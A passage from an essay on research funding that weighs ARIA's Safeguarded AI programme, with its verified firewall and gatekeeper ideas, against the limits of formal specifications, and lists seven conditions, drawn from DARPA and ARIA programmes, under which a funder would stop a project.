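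These doubts apply least to the kind of work ARIA has now chosen. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first product was a firewall, the software that decides which messages may enter a private network, with a proof that it works as specified. The specification can be fairly short. It might require that no message gets through unless it carries a valid key. An attacker who steals a key will still get in, but the owner knows the proof doesn't cover stolen keys and can guard against them separately.

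A specification is much harder to write for an AI that advises a government or runs a laboratory. Engineers might be able to forbid particular actions, but nobody has a good mathematical definition of misleading someone. So the claim that specifications become more valuable as AI improves applies only where people can write good ones. For the same reason, even an unbreakable firewall would be little evidence for the programme's original idea that gatekeepers can make the most powerful AI safe.

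### Conditions for stopping

A funder could write conditions like these into a contract or call for proposals. Each comes from one of the programmes above.

1. **Missed target.** End a phase if the system fails a test that the funder and contractor agreed before the phase began. They should also agree on anything that changes the test's difficulty. In DARPA's speech programme, this would have included the grammar.
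2. **No user.** If a system meets its targets but the intended user doesn't want it, stop developing the product and decide separately whether to continue the research. DARPA ended both at once in its speech programme. It did eventually pay for a study of what the groups had achieved and where they had failed, which a funder could include in the original budget.
3. **Success only in demonstrations.** Stop adding demonstrations if the contractor can pass them only with parts made for the occasion. DARPA could have tested its vehicle on an unfamiliar road each time, and counted how much of the researchers' software it used.
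4. **Overtaken by general models.** Cancel a specialised system if a general model already does the job, or will probably do it before the contractor can deliver. A funder in ARIA's position could try every major new model on a fixed set of sample tasks and publish the score that would end the project.
5. **A failed assumption about other people.** Review the project if it depends on a decision that governments or companies now seem unlikely to make. Safeguarded AI needed them to accept gatekeepers and to keep dangerous models off the open market. The funder should name such assumptions at the start and set a date for checking each one.
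6. **No good proposal.** Make no award if none of the applicants meets the standard, as ARIA's current call allows. The funder should say in advance where the unspent money will go, so that nobody feels obliged to spend it on the best of a weak group.
7. **Attacks that bypass the proof.** Stop extending a verified system to new uses if the red team keeps getting in without breaking the proof. The remaining money should then go to improving the specification or the surrounding equipment, because a longer proof of the same property won't keep the attackers out.
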